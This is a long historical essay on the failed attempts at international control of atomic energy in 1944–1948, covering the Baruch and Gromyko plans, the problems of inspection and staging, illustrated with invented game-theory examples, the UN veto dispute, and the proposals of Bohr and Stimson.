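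Stalin also had at least one chance to explore a deal without going through Baruch. On 18 November the American ambassador, Walter Bedell Smith, asked to see him. The deputy foreign minister, Vladimir Dekanozov, passed on the request in *Cable No. 641, Dekanozov to Cde. Stalin* (1946). Smith had met Truman twice in Washington, wanted to report Truman's views on atomic control, and would take Stalin's views back to him. Dekanozov replied that Stalin was on holiday, and Smith said the meeting could wait until soon after Stalin's return. The cable does not record what Stalin decided. American Scientist notes that Truman and Stalin never held a summit in the years that followed, but Truman was no more eager for one than Stalin was.

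Soviet signals in New York remained mixed. On 8 December, Australia's UN delegation cabled home that Molotov's deputy, Andrei Vyshinsky, seemed to have instructions to concede nothing. Two days later Molotov conditionally offered to accept international verification of information about armed forces. The Australians complained that month that their allies were increasingly willing to accept "ambiguous and plausible compromises", so some Western delegates evidently thought the Soviet offers had some substance. The Americans had less reason for hope. In a rare private exchange, the Soviet diplomat A. A. Sobolev had told one of Baruch's aides that Moscow was not interested in Baruch's proposals, according to OSTI.

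### The offers of 1947 and 1948

The best evidence for Soviet flexibility came after Baruch had resigned. The Grey River Argus (1947) reported that in May 1947 Gromyko said his government still supported international control, but that effective inspection did not require unlimited powers, which no sovereign state could accept. On 11 June he presented a proposal far more specific than his plan of the year before.

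The Soviet proposal called for an International Control Commission, within the framework of the Security Council and with its own inspectors. The inspectors would periodically visit mines and plants, check stocks of atomic material and study production as far as control required. They could also carry out special investigations of suspected violations. The commission would make recommendations to governments and to the Security Council, while nations would keep owning and running their plants. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a French chemist who had advised his country's delegation, asked in a 1986 article whether the proposal was a forerunner of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which nations also keep their plants and international inspectors visit them.

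In a year, Gromyko had moved from proposing laws that each country would enforce on itself to proposing foreign inspectors with a right to investigate. But inspectors who visited known plants at intervals were unlikely to find a secret one, and the proposal did not explain how they would come to suspect one existed. The Security Council would decide on any punishment, and its permanent members would keep their veto. That June, the press caption *Russian Atomic Control Plan* reported Moscow's insistence that the system must rest on "the immediate outlawing of atomic weapons".

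One way to judge an offer is by what it would require of the government making it. In 1947 the Soviet Union was building a secret plutonium plant in the Urals, and it would have had to open that plant to inspectors or break the treaty it was proposing. That would have been a large concession, but the Soviets would have had to make it only after the United States had promised to destroy its bombs, and Stalin had little reason to expect that promise. Baruch's offer had the same weakness with the roles reversed, because it put the largest American sacrifice last.

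The Soviet government blamed the Americans for the lack of progress. In a speech to the General Assembly in September 1947, published as *Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, its delegate complained that the United States had led the opposition to the June proposal because it believed it could keep its monopoly.

In the autumn of 1948 the Soviet delegation dropped its demand that a ban on atomic weapons come before controls. It proposed separate treaties for the ban and the controls, both to take effect at the same time. This was a real change, since Gromyko had argued in the Security Council only that June for putting the ban first. The two sides were still far apart, because a country can destroy bombs in weeks but an international inspectorate takes years to build. If both treaties had taken effect on the same day, the United States might still have been disarmed long before anyone could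 inspect the Soviet Union.

In the same debate, one delegate suggested another possible compromise, quotas that would divide uranium and atomic fuel fairly among countries so that no international body would have to own them. This should have interested the Soviet government, whose main complaint was about ownership. Its delegation's private instructions survive in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Draft Directive on the Establishment of a Quota System for Atomic Production* (1948), which is marked "approved" by hand. The delegates were not to agree to any quotas. They could discuss them only to find out what other powers thought and to show that quotas did not solve the main problem of banning the bomb.

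The directive's reason for refusing was that quotas would give the Americans and British an excuse to demand an international control body, which would "certainly be turned into a tool of the Anglo-Americans against the USSR". A government that wrote this in private was unlikely to have trusted the inspectors it had publicly proposed the year before.

There are two reasons not to conclude too much from this draft. Someone added a phrase by hand that limited that sentence to the period when there was no ban and the Americans and British had many atomic bombs. A control body might therefore have been tolerable after a ban, as Soviet diplomats had claimed all along. The drafter also took two paragraphs to explain why it was "a mistake" to think that quotas could help the Soviet Union defeat the ownership plan. That argument would have been unnecessary unless somebody in the Soviet government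 had favoured quotas, or at least the drafter feared that somebody would.

The offers show that Soviet terms could change and did move towards inspection of national plants, but not that Stalin would have let the inspectors do their work. The United States and its allies preferred their own plan and never forced him to decide whether he would.

### Gromyko's recollection

Some forty years after the talks, Gromyko said he had no doubt that Stalin would have insisted on building a Soviet bomb. He added that Stalin knew very well that Truman would keep the American bombs. Historians often quote the remark, as Holloway does in his essay for the Wilson Center, because no other Soviet participant was so close to the negotiations and lived so long afterwards.

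But Gromyko was in his thirties in 1946 and carried out instructions that others wrote. He was drawing a conclusion after four decades of the arms race, and did not claim that Stalin had told him this. His son published the words in a 2009 book, twenty years after Gromyko's death. By the 1980s Gromyko also had little reason to present his 1946 speeches as a real attempt to reach agreement, since the outcome was well known.

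His two sentences also support different conclusions. If Stalin was determined to have a bomb regardless, nothing the Americans offered could have changed the outcome. But if he was determined because he was sure Truman would keep the American bombs, a US government that gave them up early might have changed his mind, though no such government was in prospect. Gromyko seems to have believed both, and we cannot tell from his recollection which reason mattered more to Stalin.

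### Fear, status and secrecy

Historians give several reasons why Stalin would have refused, and they tend not to separate them. He may have feared an American attack, wanted the Soviet Union to rank as an equal of the United States, or ruled too much through secrecy to let foreigners inspect the country. These reasons lead to different predictions about what he would have accepted.

| Stalin's main concern | What he might have accepted | What he would have refused | Evidence that fits badly |
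|---|---|---|---|
| **Fear of attack** | Strict inspection, if the American bombs went first | Revealing mines and factories while the United States still had bombs | He did not expect a war soon |
| **Equal status** | Joint control by the great powers, with vetoes | An Authority that Washington's allies could outvote him in | He proposed that nobody should have the bomb |
| **Secrecy** | A ban without inspectors, or inspectors confined to known plants | Inspectors who could go anywhere, whatever the Americans gave up | He approved permanent inspection in November 1946 |

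Fear explains the order of steps that the Soviet government wanted. A survey of uranium would have shown American planners where to aim, at a time when they already had a list of 17 Soviet cities. But Stalin does not seem to have expected an attack in 1946. That September, the Bulgarian leader Georgi Dimitrov wrote in his diary that Andrei Zhdanov, one of Stalin's closest colleagues, had told him that Stalin ruled out a new war in the near future and considered talk of war blackmail. If so, Stalin worried more about American pressure than about an attack.

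Stalin's response to another American offer is also hard to explain by fear alone. In 1946 Byrnes proposed a treaty to keep Germany disarmed, which should have appealed to a country that Germany had just devastated. According to Pechatnov, 38 senior Soviet officials gave written opinions on it in May, and almost all recommended refusing. Litvinov, the supposed moderate, warned that if the treaty guaranteed Soviet security, many Soviet claims elsewhere "would lose their meaning". The officials already knew what Stalin thought, so their opinions were hardly independent. But they were prepared to turn down a guarantee of security because it would weaken their hold on territory they had won.

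Plenty of evidence shows that Stalin cared about status. When the French seated Molotov in the second row at a parade in Paris in August 1946, among the representatives of small countries, he walked out, and Stalin praised him for it. In November Stalin scolded Molotov for not claiming a Soviet role in the former mandate territories, on the grounds that the country could no longer count itself insignificant there. Molotov's public complaint that Baruch's plan was a "veiled monopoly" for the United States fits this concern, as does the wish for a joint "Russian-American" proposal. A different American plan could have at least partly addressed the concern by keeping the veto or giving Moscow a larger share in running the Authority.

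If the real obstacle was Soviet secrecy, changing the plan's voting rules or stages would not have helped much. Stalin's government hid its famine, its camps and its poverty as well as its bomb project. Molotov did not even want to report how many soldiers were stationed inside the country. Pechatnov adds that Stalin needed an external enemy to keep his lieutenants under control. If so, he might not have wanted an agreement on any terms.

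Secrecy also best explains later Soviet behavior. Bischof points out that the Soviet Union kept refusing intrusive inspection long after it had its own bombs and superpower status. If fear or wounded pride had been the main obstacle, resistance should have weakened as the Soviet arsenal grew. This is not conclusive, because the American arsenal grew too and gave Soviet leaders new reasons for fear.

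Stalin would almost certainly have rejected any agreement that stopped his bomb project while the Americans kept their bombs, or that let foreign inspectors move freely around the Soviet Union. He might have signed a ban on atomic weapons with inspectors limited to known plants and a veto over punishment for violations. There is no sign that Truman, the Senate or Baruch would have accepted that treaty, and no proof that Stalin would have kept it.

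### What the archives could still change

Russian archivists have published many volumes of documents on the bomb project since the 1990s, but historians still cannot read a considerable part of Stalin's personal papers. Even full access might not show whether he would have accepted an agreement. Pechatnov notes that Stalin and Molotov wrote to each other only when one or both were away from Moscow. When they were together they talked, and usually nobody took notes. The letters he studied also barely mention American atomic diplomacy, which he attributes to the agenda of the foreign ministers' meetings and to the two men's habit of keeping subjects separate.

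More documents could still fill some gaps. The Special Committee's instructions to the UNAEC delegation might show whether Beria's officials saw inspection as a threat to the bomb project and how they planned to deal with it. Drafts of the June 1947 proposal might show whether its drafters wanted it accepted, and the papers behind the quota directive might show who had favoured quotas. A record of Stalin's response to Smith's request would show whether he was curious about what Truman had in mind.

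The most important discovery would be a private instruction, like the Trieste cables, listing what Stalin would concede on inspection, the veto or the order of steps if the Americans also made concessions. It would show that he had been willing to bargain and would seriously weaken Holloway's reading. A plan to sign a treaty while keeping the Urals plant secret would be equally important, because it would show that even the limited agreement he might have signed would have been worthless.

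## Could any scheme have been safe for both sides?

Stalin would probably have refused any treaty that stopped his bomb project. But even if he and Truman had both wanted one, they would still have had to settle who gave things up first, how much foreign inspectors could see and what would happen to a country that cheated. If no answers were safe for both countries, better intentions would not have been enough.

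### Who goes first

The idea of moving to international control in stages came more from Acheson's committee than from its consultants, whose first draft specified only that a survey of raw materials come first. Bush objected that a single step would leave the Soviet Union the stronger military power, because the United States was sending its army home. Groves wanted the report to show where Americans would stand if someone "suddenly doublecrossed them". The consultants disliked writing distrust of the Soviet Union into their plan, but added a section on stages because they thought someone else would write it if they did not.

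Wallace (1946), in *Achieving an Atmosphere of Mutual Trust and Confidence*, a letter to Truman of 23 July, asked how Americans would feel if Russia alone had the bomb, and also had long-range bombers and air bases within a thousand miles of the American coast. Comparing the talks to a card game, he argued that the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium and thorium, while the United States held bombs, working factories, bombers and bases. In his view, Baruch was asking the Soviet Union to show both cards at once before the Americans decided whether to go on playing. Wallace wanted a treaty that set out "a definite sequence of events" instead.

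The Department of Commerce published the letter on 18 September because it seemed about to leak, according to Papers Past's *WALLACE AGAIN*, a press report of the time. Truman demanded Wallace's resignation two days later. In the public row that followed, Baruch called Wallace's account of his plan "misinformation or complete distortion", and Wallace answered that Baruch's "stern and inflexible" attitude had caused the deadlock, according to the notes to *Telephone Message from Bernard Baruch for Eleanor Roosevelt*.

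Baruch had some grounds for complaint. Three weeks before Wallace wrote, the American delegation had told the UNAEC that the treaty would fix the order and timing of the stages, including when national atomic weapons became illegal. The United States would also have had to reveal some scientific information early. But the delegation proposed no dates, and the UNAEC's first report recommended that the commission decide when each stage was complete. The Soviet Union could count on two of the commission's twelve votes, so it might have done everything the treaty required and still had to wait for its rivals to agree that it had done so.

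An example with invented numbers shows why the order of the steps mattered. Suppose a treaty has three stages. First the Soviet Union reveals its uranium deposits, then it opens its atomic plants and stops its bomb project, and finally the United States gives up its bombs. No treaty is worth 0 to each country, and a completed treaty is worth 8 to each because it prevents an arms race. If the treaty collapses before the end, the United States keeps what it has learned, and the Soviet Union has lost secrecy and time.

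| When the treaty collapses | Value to the United States | Value to the Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Before it starts | 0 | 0 |
| After the Soviet Union reveals its uranium | +4 | −4 |
| After the Soviet Union opens its plants and stops its bomb project | +9 | −9 |
| Never (the United States gives up its bombs) | +8 | +8 |

After the first stage, the United States would get 4 by leaving and can hope for at least 8 by staying, so it stays. After the second stage, it would get 9 by leaving and 8 by finishing, so it leaves. Soviet leaders can foresee this, so after the first stage they would leave and lose 4 rather than stay and expect to lose 9. They would therefore lose 4 by joining and nothing by staying out, so they don't join. The treaty never begins, even though both countries would have preferred completing it to having no treaty.

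The United States has an exit option in this example because it moves last. It can collect the Soviet concessions and then decide whether to make its own. If it valued the completed treaty at 10 instead of 8, it would carry out its own concessions, but Soviet leaders could not reliably know this. If they thought the chance of its doing so was p, joining would be worth 8p − 9(1 − p) to them, which is positive only if p is above 9/17, or about 53 per cent. Truman wrote to Baruch in July that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that the rest of the world could not arm against it, terms that left the Americans to decide when they were sure.

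The Gromyko Plan gave the exit option to the Soviet Union, since the United States would have destroyed its bombs before any inspectors were at work. The columnist Walter Lippmann nevertheless thought the Soviet plan suited the United States better militarily than Baruch's, because Americans would have kept their knowledge and their ability to make new bombs quickly. A country can rebuild bombs it has destroyed, but it cannot undo revealing to a rival where its uranium is. The delegates ran into part of this difficulty in 1947, when the Soviet Union proposed an amendment on destroying atomic weapons that did not mention the fissionable material inside them. The American delegate replied that control of this material was the real issue, and the commission could not agree on what "destruction" meant.

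Smaller, alternating steps would have made leaving less tempting. Suppose each country divides its concessions, worth 9 points in the example, into ten equal parts, and the two take turns making them. A country that left after receiving a part would be ahead by only 0.9 points and would give up a treaty worth 8, so neither would have a good reason to leave, even near the end. The State Department's plan of December 1945 moved in this direction with its overlapping stages. The Soviet Union's 1948 proposal for two simultaneous treaties did not, because inspectors would still have come too late.

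Some of the concessions could easily have been made in stages. The Americans could have dismantled their seven or so bombs one at a time, and the Soviets could have opened one region after another to geologists. But the Soviet bomb project depended on a few sites, and a single visit to the most important one could have given away most of what the Soviet Union had to lose.

### How much inspection would have been safe?

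Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this problem the transparency-security trade-off. Inspectors have to see enough to catch a country that cheats, but what they see may also help their own governments attack or outbuild it. The trade-off is severe when a small gain in the chance of detecting cheating requires exposing a lot of military information.

In their model, one state might arm and the other might monitor it. Let τ be the chance that monitoring detects a secret weapons programme in a given period. There is a lowest level, τmin, that deters cheating, and a highest level, τmax, at which the monitoring state would still rather keep the treaty than exploit what it has learned. If spies and other unilateral methods cannot reach τmin, an agreement is possible only when

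τmin ≤ τmax

To apply this to 1946, take the United States as the monitoring state and the Soviet Union as the one that might arm. In slightly simplified notation, the Soviet Union will not cheat in secret if

δ(λ + τ(1 − λ))S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds within the period, and k is its cost. W is the value to the Soviet Union of having the bomb, and V is what it would get if the treaty ended. S is what the two countries together save by avoiding an arms race, and δ discounts the future. The right side of the inequality is the temptation to cheat. The left side is the largest reward the United States could offer for compliance, multiplied by the chance that it would detect cheating and withdraw the reward.

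The inspections are safe for the Soviet Union if

1 − k + δE(τ) + δ(λW + (1 − λ)V) ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

E(τ) is what the United States could gain by using the inspectors' information to attack or pursue an arms race. The right side is everything the two countries can divide between them. If E(τ) plus the Soviet gain from expelling the inspectors and arming openly exceeds that total, no division of the benefits will keep both countries in the treaty.

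As an invented example, let δ be 0.9, λ 0.3 and k 0.1, which gives the two countries ten units to divide. Suppose an arms race destroys one unit (S = 1) and leaves six for the United States and three for the Soviet Union (V = 3), while a successful secret bomb would raise the Soviet share to six (W = 6). The first condition then requires inspectors to have about a 70 per cent chance of detecting a secret programme. The second requires E to be no more than about 6.2.

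| Type of inspection (all figures invented) | Chance of detection | E while the United States has bombs | E after it has given them up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional visits to known plants | 30% | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Permanent staff at known plants | 50% | 6.2 | 6.0 |
| Searches anywhere, after notice | 80% | 7.0 | 6.1 |
| Free travel and surveys from the air | 95% | 8.0 | 6.2 |

While the United States has bombs, the first two types of inspection are safe but too weak, and the last two are strong enough but dangerous, so no treaty works. Once the bombs are gone, either of the last two types would satisfy both countries. The example keeps the other figures fixed for simplicity, though in practice they would change too.

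This is why inspection was so hard to separate from the question of stages. The Soviet Union would have been safest admitting inspectors after the United States had disarmed, but the United States would have been safest keeping its bombs until the inspectors were at work.

The locations of Soviet atomic plants were an obvious example of information that bombers could use. Even with only a few bombs, the United States might have set the Soviet project back by years if it had known where to drop them. A plutonium plant is large, takes years to build and cannot be moved. The geologists and inspectors in Baruch's plan would have had to find any such plant, because their job was to look for secret ones.

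Soviet leaders had evidence of the danger. Wallace described a "school of military thinking" that wanted to attack Russia before it had atomic bombs. He called the idea immoral, and also stupid because the Red Army would respond by occupying all of continental Europe. The Soviet army therefore gave the plants some protection, so E may have risen less steeply than in the table. Nobody can estimate E well enough to say whether τmin was above τmax in 1946.

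Judging by the model, some treaty features would have helped. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissionable material with a ban on turning it into weapons. The plants that make the material are few, large and slow, so inspectors can watch them fairly easily. Assembling a weapon is quick, needs little space and can be done at any military base. The American planners had therefore chosen the activity that was easier to inspect. But Coe and Vaynman also expect inspection to be more dangerous for a state that controls its press, hides its economic condition and keeps the relevant plants under military control. The Soviet Union was an extreme case, with its secret police running the bomb project.

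Inspections can also harm a country by exposing its weakness. Britain opposed them between the world wars partly because the Admiralty feared they would reveal how small its stocks of war material had become. The great powers did agree to limit large warships in those years, because spies and newspapers could track battleship construction without inspectors. No such method could have reassured Washington about a plant deep inside the Soviet Union in 1946.

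Americans had secrets to protect too. A 1951 CIA report, which Coe and Vaynman quote, warned that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviets to hide weapons but would also reveal more about the United States, and it recommended limiting them. In the 1980s, American negotiators proposed inspections "anytime anywhere" to enforce a ban on medium-range missiles, then decided they could not accept their own proposal. The two sides reached agreement in 1987 after the Americans suggested more limited inspections, including a sensor at one factory that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of the others. Better procedures had eased the trade-off between detection and secrecy. But by then both countries had thousands of nuclear weapons, and neither could have disarmed the other by learning the location of one factory.

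Coe and Vaynman also conclude, surprisingly, that without the trade-off a deal is always possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. With good enough monitoring, the other state would learn of any cheating at once and could respond as it would have without a treaty. This fits the Baruch Plan less well, because even with perfect inspection, the United States would have given up the weapons it might have used to respond. Their appendix extends the main results to two states that can both arm, but that is not quite the same as one state dismantling an arsenal it already has.

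Coe and Vaynman accept that neutral inspectors could in principle avoid the trade-off by visiting every plant and reporting only whether a country was keeping the treaty. But both sides would have to trust the inspectors to report cheating and to keep everything else secret. In the 1990s, American intelligence reportedly penetrated the United Nations inspections in Iraq and used them to help opponents of Saddam Hussein.

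Qualified neutral inspectors would have been hard to find in 1946. No neutral country had built a plant like Oak Ridge or Hanford, so most people who understood such plants were American or had worked with Americans. Soviet officials already expected the Authority's international staff to serve Washington. Neutral inspectors might still have helped by deciding when a stage was complete, since the Soviet Union would not have had to rely on a vote it expected to lose. But if they had found a secret plant, they would have had to say where it was, and they could not have made anyone close it.

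### Did the veto matter?

Baruch proposed to punish violators and deny them a veto over the punishment. Lippmann attacked the idea on 20 June 1946, within a week of Baruch's speech. He argued that once the Soviet Union had accepted a treaty, it could not veto the everyday work that the treaty gave to the Authority. If it broke the treaty by secretly making bombs, he argued, the only remedy would be war, and no veto could prevent other countries from fighting. He compared this with the American Constitution, which did not say what to do if a state seceded.

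Acheson and the consultants had already opposed fixed penalties when they met Baruch's team that spring. Acheson thought of the plan mainly as a warning device that left the response to other countries. Wallace made much the same point in his letter to Truman. He considered the veto irrelevant because, if a country violated the treaty, the others would be free to respond, including by going to war. Military leaders disagreed about sanctions. General Dwight Eisenhower and Admiral Chester Nimitz doubted that they would be effective or acceptable, while General Carl Spaatz of the air force supported them.

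One of the people working on the American plan imagined a violation by a small fictional country, "Ruritania." Its ruler sends soldiers to expel the Authority's staff and seize a factory, and he needs about a year to make a bomb. When the other members get no satisfactory explanation, they go to war with conventional weapons and bomb the factory first. The Security Council has no part in the scenario. The Soviet Union, however, had the largest army in Europe. Once the United States had given up its bombs, enforcing the treaty against Moscow would have meant fighting that army without them, and changing the voting rules would not have made this any easier.

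In *ATOMIC POWER* (January 1947), Harsch reports a conversation about the veto with an unnamed person close to the top of American diplomacy. The source said that the discovery of a secret plant would mean war at once, before the Council could vote. Removing the veto would still be useful, he thought, because the Council could then approve the war afterward as a United Nations action rather than the self-defense of a few countries. But if the Soviets accepted a real Authority, he would not "worry very much about" the veto "one way or the other."

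Baruch's defenders thought this too casual. The day after Lippmann's column, the New York Times argued that a treaty had to protect the world from an atomic ambush and that the control agency's authority must not be subject to any veto. The Spectator (1948) wrote that Gromyko's demand for a veto logically ended the scheme, because the Authority had to be sovereign in its own field. This is a good argument against letting a government veto an inspection, but a weaker one against a veto over punishment, and by December 1946 Molotov had agreed that no country could veto the inspectors' daily work.

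Baruch's opposition to the veto makes most sense for violations that nobody would go to war over. Suppose Soviet officials kept inspectors out of a reactor for a week, then for a month, and then began to withhold its records. Each incident would reduce the warning time a little, but none would justify a world war. A Soviet veto could have stopped the Council from imposing even a trade penalty. Removing the veto would have let other governments act together early, when a mild response might still have worked. A government thinking about cheating would also have known that it could not block a decision against it. Both advantages mattered because the warning time was short.

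Baruch could have obtained much of this without attacking the veto. An American memorandum of 12 July proposed that the Council treat less serious violations as procedural matters, on which no country had a veto. Article 51 of the UN Charter recognizes the right of self-defence against an armed attack, and the memorandum suggested that the treaty could define "armed attack" to include some of the steps a country would take before using a bomb. States could then have responded lawfully to a major violation without waiting for the Council. A committee of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published a draft treaty in June that kept the veto but required its members to retaliate immediately against any unauthorized atomic attack.

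The United States faced a risk as well. Lippmann warned that Baruch's rule might let a majority of other countries vote the United States into a war, and he doubted that the Senate could bind a future Congress to fight one. American officials had supported the veto in 1945 partly because they did not want the United Nations to send American forces into action without American consent.

Lippmann, Acheson and Wallace were right about the gravest violations, which Baruch talked about most. His rule would have helped with minor ones, but it did serious harm in the negotiations. It made the Soviet Union defend a veto it valued as protection against a hostile majority, when it could have been answering questions about inspectors. Bernhard Bechhoefer, who worked on arms control at the State Department, thought Baruch had let the Soviets oppose the plan "for the wrong reason".

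### Plants on both sides

The consultants proposed a different solution to the enforcement problem, a balance of plants, which would have needed no vote. If the Authority had built plants in the Soviet Union before the Soviets had to reveal much, the balance might also have helped with the stages. In the earlier example, the United States leaves after the second stage because it is 9 points ahead. If plants on Soviet soil reduced that lead to 5, the United States would do better to finish the treaty and receive 8.

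But this would have reversed the order the Americans wanted. They would have had to share their industrial methods, and help build plants that could make bomb material, before they knew what the Soviet Union already had. The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 forbade the exchange of industrial information until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. A treaty could have overridden the act, but only with congressional approval. Building the plants would also have taken years, and the United States would have kept its bombs in the meantime.

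An equal number of plants would not have made the two countries equally safe. Everyone would have known where the Soviet plants were, and American bombers were based much closer to them than any Soviet aircraft were to Oak Ridge or Hanford. The Soviet government might also have wanted more plants than the balance allowed, because it hoped to use atomic power in regions without coal or good transport. It would have needed permission from a body in which it was usually outvoted, and a disagreement over electricity could have become a dispute about war.

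Each side would also have worried that the other might seize its plants first. Both the American and the Soviet plans aimed to eliminate nuclear weapons, and this fear would have been worst once nobody had any, because even a few could then have been decisive. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred weapons can be monitored less strictly than a limit of zero, since a country that cheats by a few weapons gains much less.

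Two governments that wanted a treaty could therefore have made the stages fairer and left the veto in place. It is much less clear that they could have found a safe level of inspection while one had the bomb and the other was trying to build it. Balancing atomic plants between the two countries would have made that period less dangerous for the Soviet Union, but it would have required the United States to help its main rival towards a bomb before having any assurance that the treaty would last.

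## Was an earlier or smaller agreement available?

Any treaty was most at risk while the United States had the bomb and the Soviet Union was trying to build it. Several people wanted to talk to Moscow before that period began or soon after, and others suggested much smaller steps than creating an international authority.

### Bohr's appeal in 1944

Niels Bohr wanted Roosevelt and Churchill to tell Stalin about the bomb before anyone used it. He met Churchill in May 1944, set out his reasoning in a memorandum in July, and met Roosevelt in August. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Bohr expected an arms race after the war and thought only international control could prevent it. He wanted a complete exchange of information, cooperation among scientists and some "guarantee of common security". He gave no details about inspection, stages, raw materials or what would happen to existing plants and weapons.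 Because Bohr proposed a conversation without specific terms, nobody can say whether Stalin would have accepted an agreement.

Churchill wanted Britain and the United States to keep the bomb to themselves and use their monopoly to secure the peace. The Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control* shows that Roosevelt had also limited his own freedom to act in the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, when he and Churchill promised not to give anyone else information about the bomb without each other's consent. To take Bohr's advice, Roosevelt would have had to persuade Churchill or break his word. Instead, on 18 September 1944, weeks after seeing Bohr, he agreed with Churchill at Hyde Park to keep the bomb in the "utmost secrecy", and they rejected telling the world about it in preparation for an international agreement.

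Roosevelt did not show this agreement to his advisers, but Vannevar Bush guessed its direction from a conversation a few days later. In a *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* dated 25 September (Atomic Archive, 1944), Bush wrote that he was appalled because the president seemed to have thought the matter only part way through. Officials meanwhile treated Bohr as a possible security risk. In a second *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* from that month (Atomic Archive, 1944), Bush wrote that he and Groves had discussed Bohr's contacts with Supreme Court Justice Felix Frankfurter and decided there was little danger that Bohr would reveal anything important.

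Bohr had more success with the advisers than with the leaders. The Arms Control Association credits him with persuading Bush and Conant that wartime secrecy should give way to a supranational control authority. On 30 September they proposed an international organisation with free access to every atomic laboratory, factory and military site in the world. They gave the proposal to Stimson, but neither he nor Bush sent it to Roosevelt.

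Truman had another chance to warn Stalin in the summer of 1945. In June, Stimson's committee on atomic policy recommended telling the Soviets that the United States was working on the bomb and expected to use it against Japan. It added that Truman might suggest later talks on making the weapon "an aid to peace". At Potsdam on 24 July, Truman walked over to Stalin without his own interpreter and mentioned a new weapon of unusual destructive force, but said nothing about talks.

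Bohr's approach is the only one of these candidates that would have reached Stalin before he ordered his crash programme. It would also have given away little, because Stalin already knew from his spies that his allies were hiding the project from him. Telling him would at least have removed that grievance. But in 1944 his own project was small, and he may not have thought the bomb important enough to bargain over. Even if he had agreed to talks that year, he could still have ordered the crash programme two weeks after Hiroshima, as he did.

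### Stimson's direct approach

Stimson reversed his position on the Soviet Union within two months. On 21 July 1945 Stimson gave Truman a paper questioning whether the United States could safely share the bomb under any system of control before the Soviet Union granted its people basic liberties. By September he had decided that demanding such a change would cause so much resentment that it would make an agreement less likely. Stimson (1945), in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, suggested offering Moscow three things:

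- The United States would stop making and improving bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to do the same.
- It would impound its existing bombs, on American soil, if all three governments promised never to use one in war unless all three consented.
- The three countries might share the commercial and humanitarian benefits of atomic energy.

Under Stimson's proposal, France and China could join later, and the agreement would eventually become part of the United Nations system. Stimson cared most that the offer come from the United States, with British backing, because he thought the Soviets would not take seriously a proposal from a group that included many small countries.

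The rule on consent had a precedent in the Quebec Agreement, in which Roosevelt and Churchill promised not to use the bomb against anyone else without each other's consent. Stimson would in effect have extended the same right to Stalin. Congress would probably have objected to giving the Soviets a veto over American use of the bomb. When leading senators learned in 1947 that Britain had one, they insisted on ending it, and Britain gave it up the following January.

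Stimson's memorandum did not mention inspection. He told Truman that "the only way you can make a man trustworthy is to trust him". He admitted that he was gambling on Soviet good faith and might help Moscow get the bomb a little sooner. But he thought it mattered less whether the Soviet Union got the bomb in four years or twenty than whether it was a cooperative partner by then.

The cabinet discussed the idea on 21 September, Stimson's last day in office. According to Chace's 1996 article in *Foreign Affairs*, Stimson tried to separate basic science, which he wanted to share, from the design of the bomb. His colleagues soon argued over whether to "give" the Soviets the bomb, which he had not proposed. Navy Secretary James Forrestal regarded the secret as the property of the American people. Acheson, standing in for Byrnes, thought the discussion "unworthy of the subject". The next day's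 newspapers were full of reports that Wallace wanted to reveal the secret to Moscow. Senator Tom Connally, chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, called for complete secrecy.

When Truman asked for written opinions, Stimson's successor, Patterson, supported Stimson's plan without reservation. In *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*, he repeated the three terms and pointed out that they did not include revealing how to make the weapon. Acheson agreed with the direct approach but wanted more protection. According to the summary in *Pages 15-18 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023), he proposed that both sides renounce further work on atomic weapons, with enough inspection to give each confidence in the other. This filled the largest gap in Stimson's plan, but it also brought back the problem of how much foreign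 inspectors could safely see.

Truman never formally rejected the approach. He had told Stimson on 12 September that "we must take Russia into our confidence", and Acheson's assistant drafted the opening of Truman's 3 October message to Congress, but the message called for talks with Britain and Canada first. Soon afterwards Truman told reporters that if other countries wanted to catch up on industrial know-how, "they will have to do it on their own hook". Byrnes, who would have had to conduct the talks, thought the bomb gave him leverage with the Soviets and did not want to bargain it away. In August Attlee had wanted to confer with Truman and Stalin, but by November he preferred to go to the United Nations. Chace writes that nobody at the November meeting in Washington suggested talking directly to the Soviet Union.

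### Chace's case for a missed agreement

Chace argues that if Truman had followed Stimson and Acheson, the two countries "might well have reached an agreement" that checked the spread of nuclear weapons. He bases this on Stalin's motive for seeking a bomb. In August 1945 Stalin told his chief atomic physicist, Igor Kurchatov, that Hiroshima had destroyed the "equilibrium" and that a Soviet bomb would "remove a great danger from us". Chace reasons that if the danger was the American monopoly, an offer to end it might have changed Stalin's mind. He also thinks Roosevelt might have made such an offer if he had lived. But Roosevelt's agreement with Churchill at Hyde Park is strong evidence against this.

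The timing weakens Chace's argument. Stalin signed the decree for his crash programme on 20 August 1945, three weeks before Stimson's memorandum and a month before the cabinet met. Even if Truman had sent an envoy on the day of the cabinet meeting, he would have been asking Stalin to stop a project that had just become his highest priority. Stimson himself wrote that there was evidence such work might already have begun. But a month-old programme is much easier to abandon than one with factories and a working reactor, so the autumn of 1945 was probably the easiest time for Stalin to stop, if he was ever going to.

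Stimson's terms weaken Chace's argument more than the dates do. Both countries would have stopped when the Soviet Union had no bombs and the United States had a few in storage on its own soil, the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, and thousands of people who knew how to run them. If the agreement had collapsed, the Americans could have resumed production quickly, while the Soviets would have lost months or years of work. Chace writes that the aim was to avoid perpetuating a threatening monopoly, but these terms would have preserved it.

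Chace briefly suggests another idea, that Roosevelt might have explored an agreement to restrict atomic bombs to the great powers, with a specific number for each. This fits Stalin's aims better, because he could have accepted it without giving up his bomb. Chace does not identify anyone who proposed it in 1945, and he admits that it would have been "a very hard sell". Truman would have had to persuade Congress to approve a Soviet atomic arsenal when senators objected even to sharing science.

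Asking Stalin what he wanted would still have been worthwhile. Acheson thought talks could begin without telling the Soviets much more than the world already knew, so a private approach would have risked little even if it failed. Truman might have learned whether Stalin cared most about the American stockpile, a share in atomic power or keeping foreigners out. This is a good argument for sending an envoy, but it gives little reason to think the envoy would have secured a treaty.

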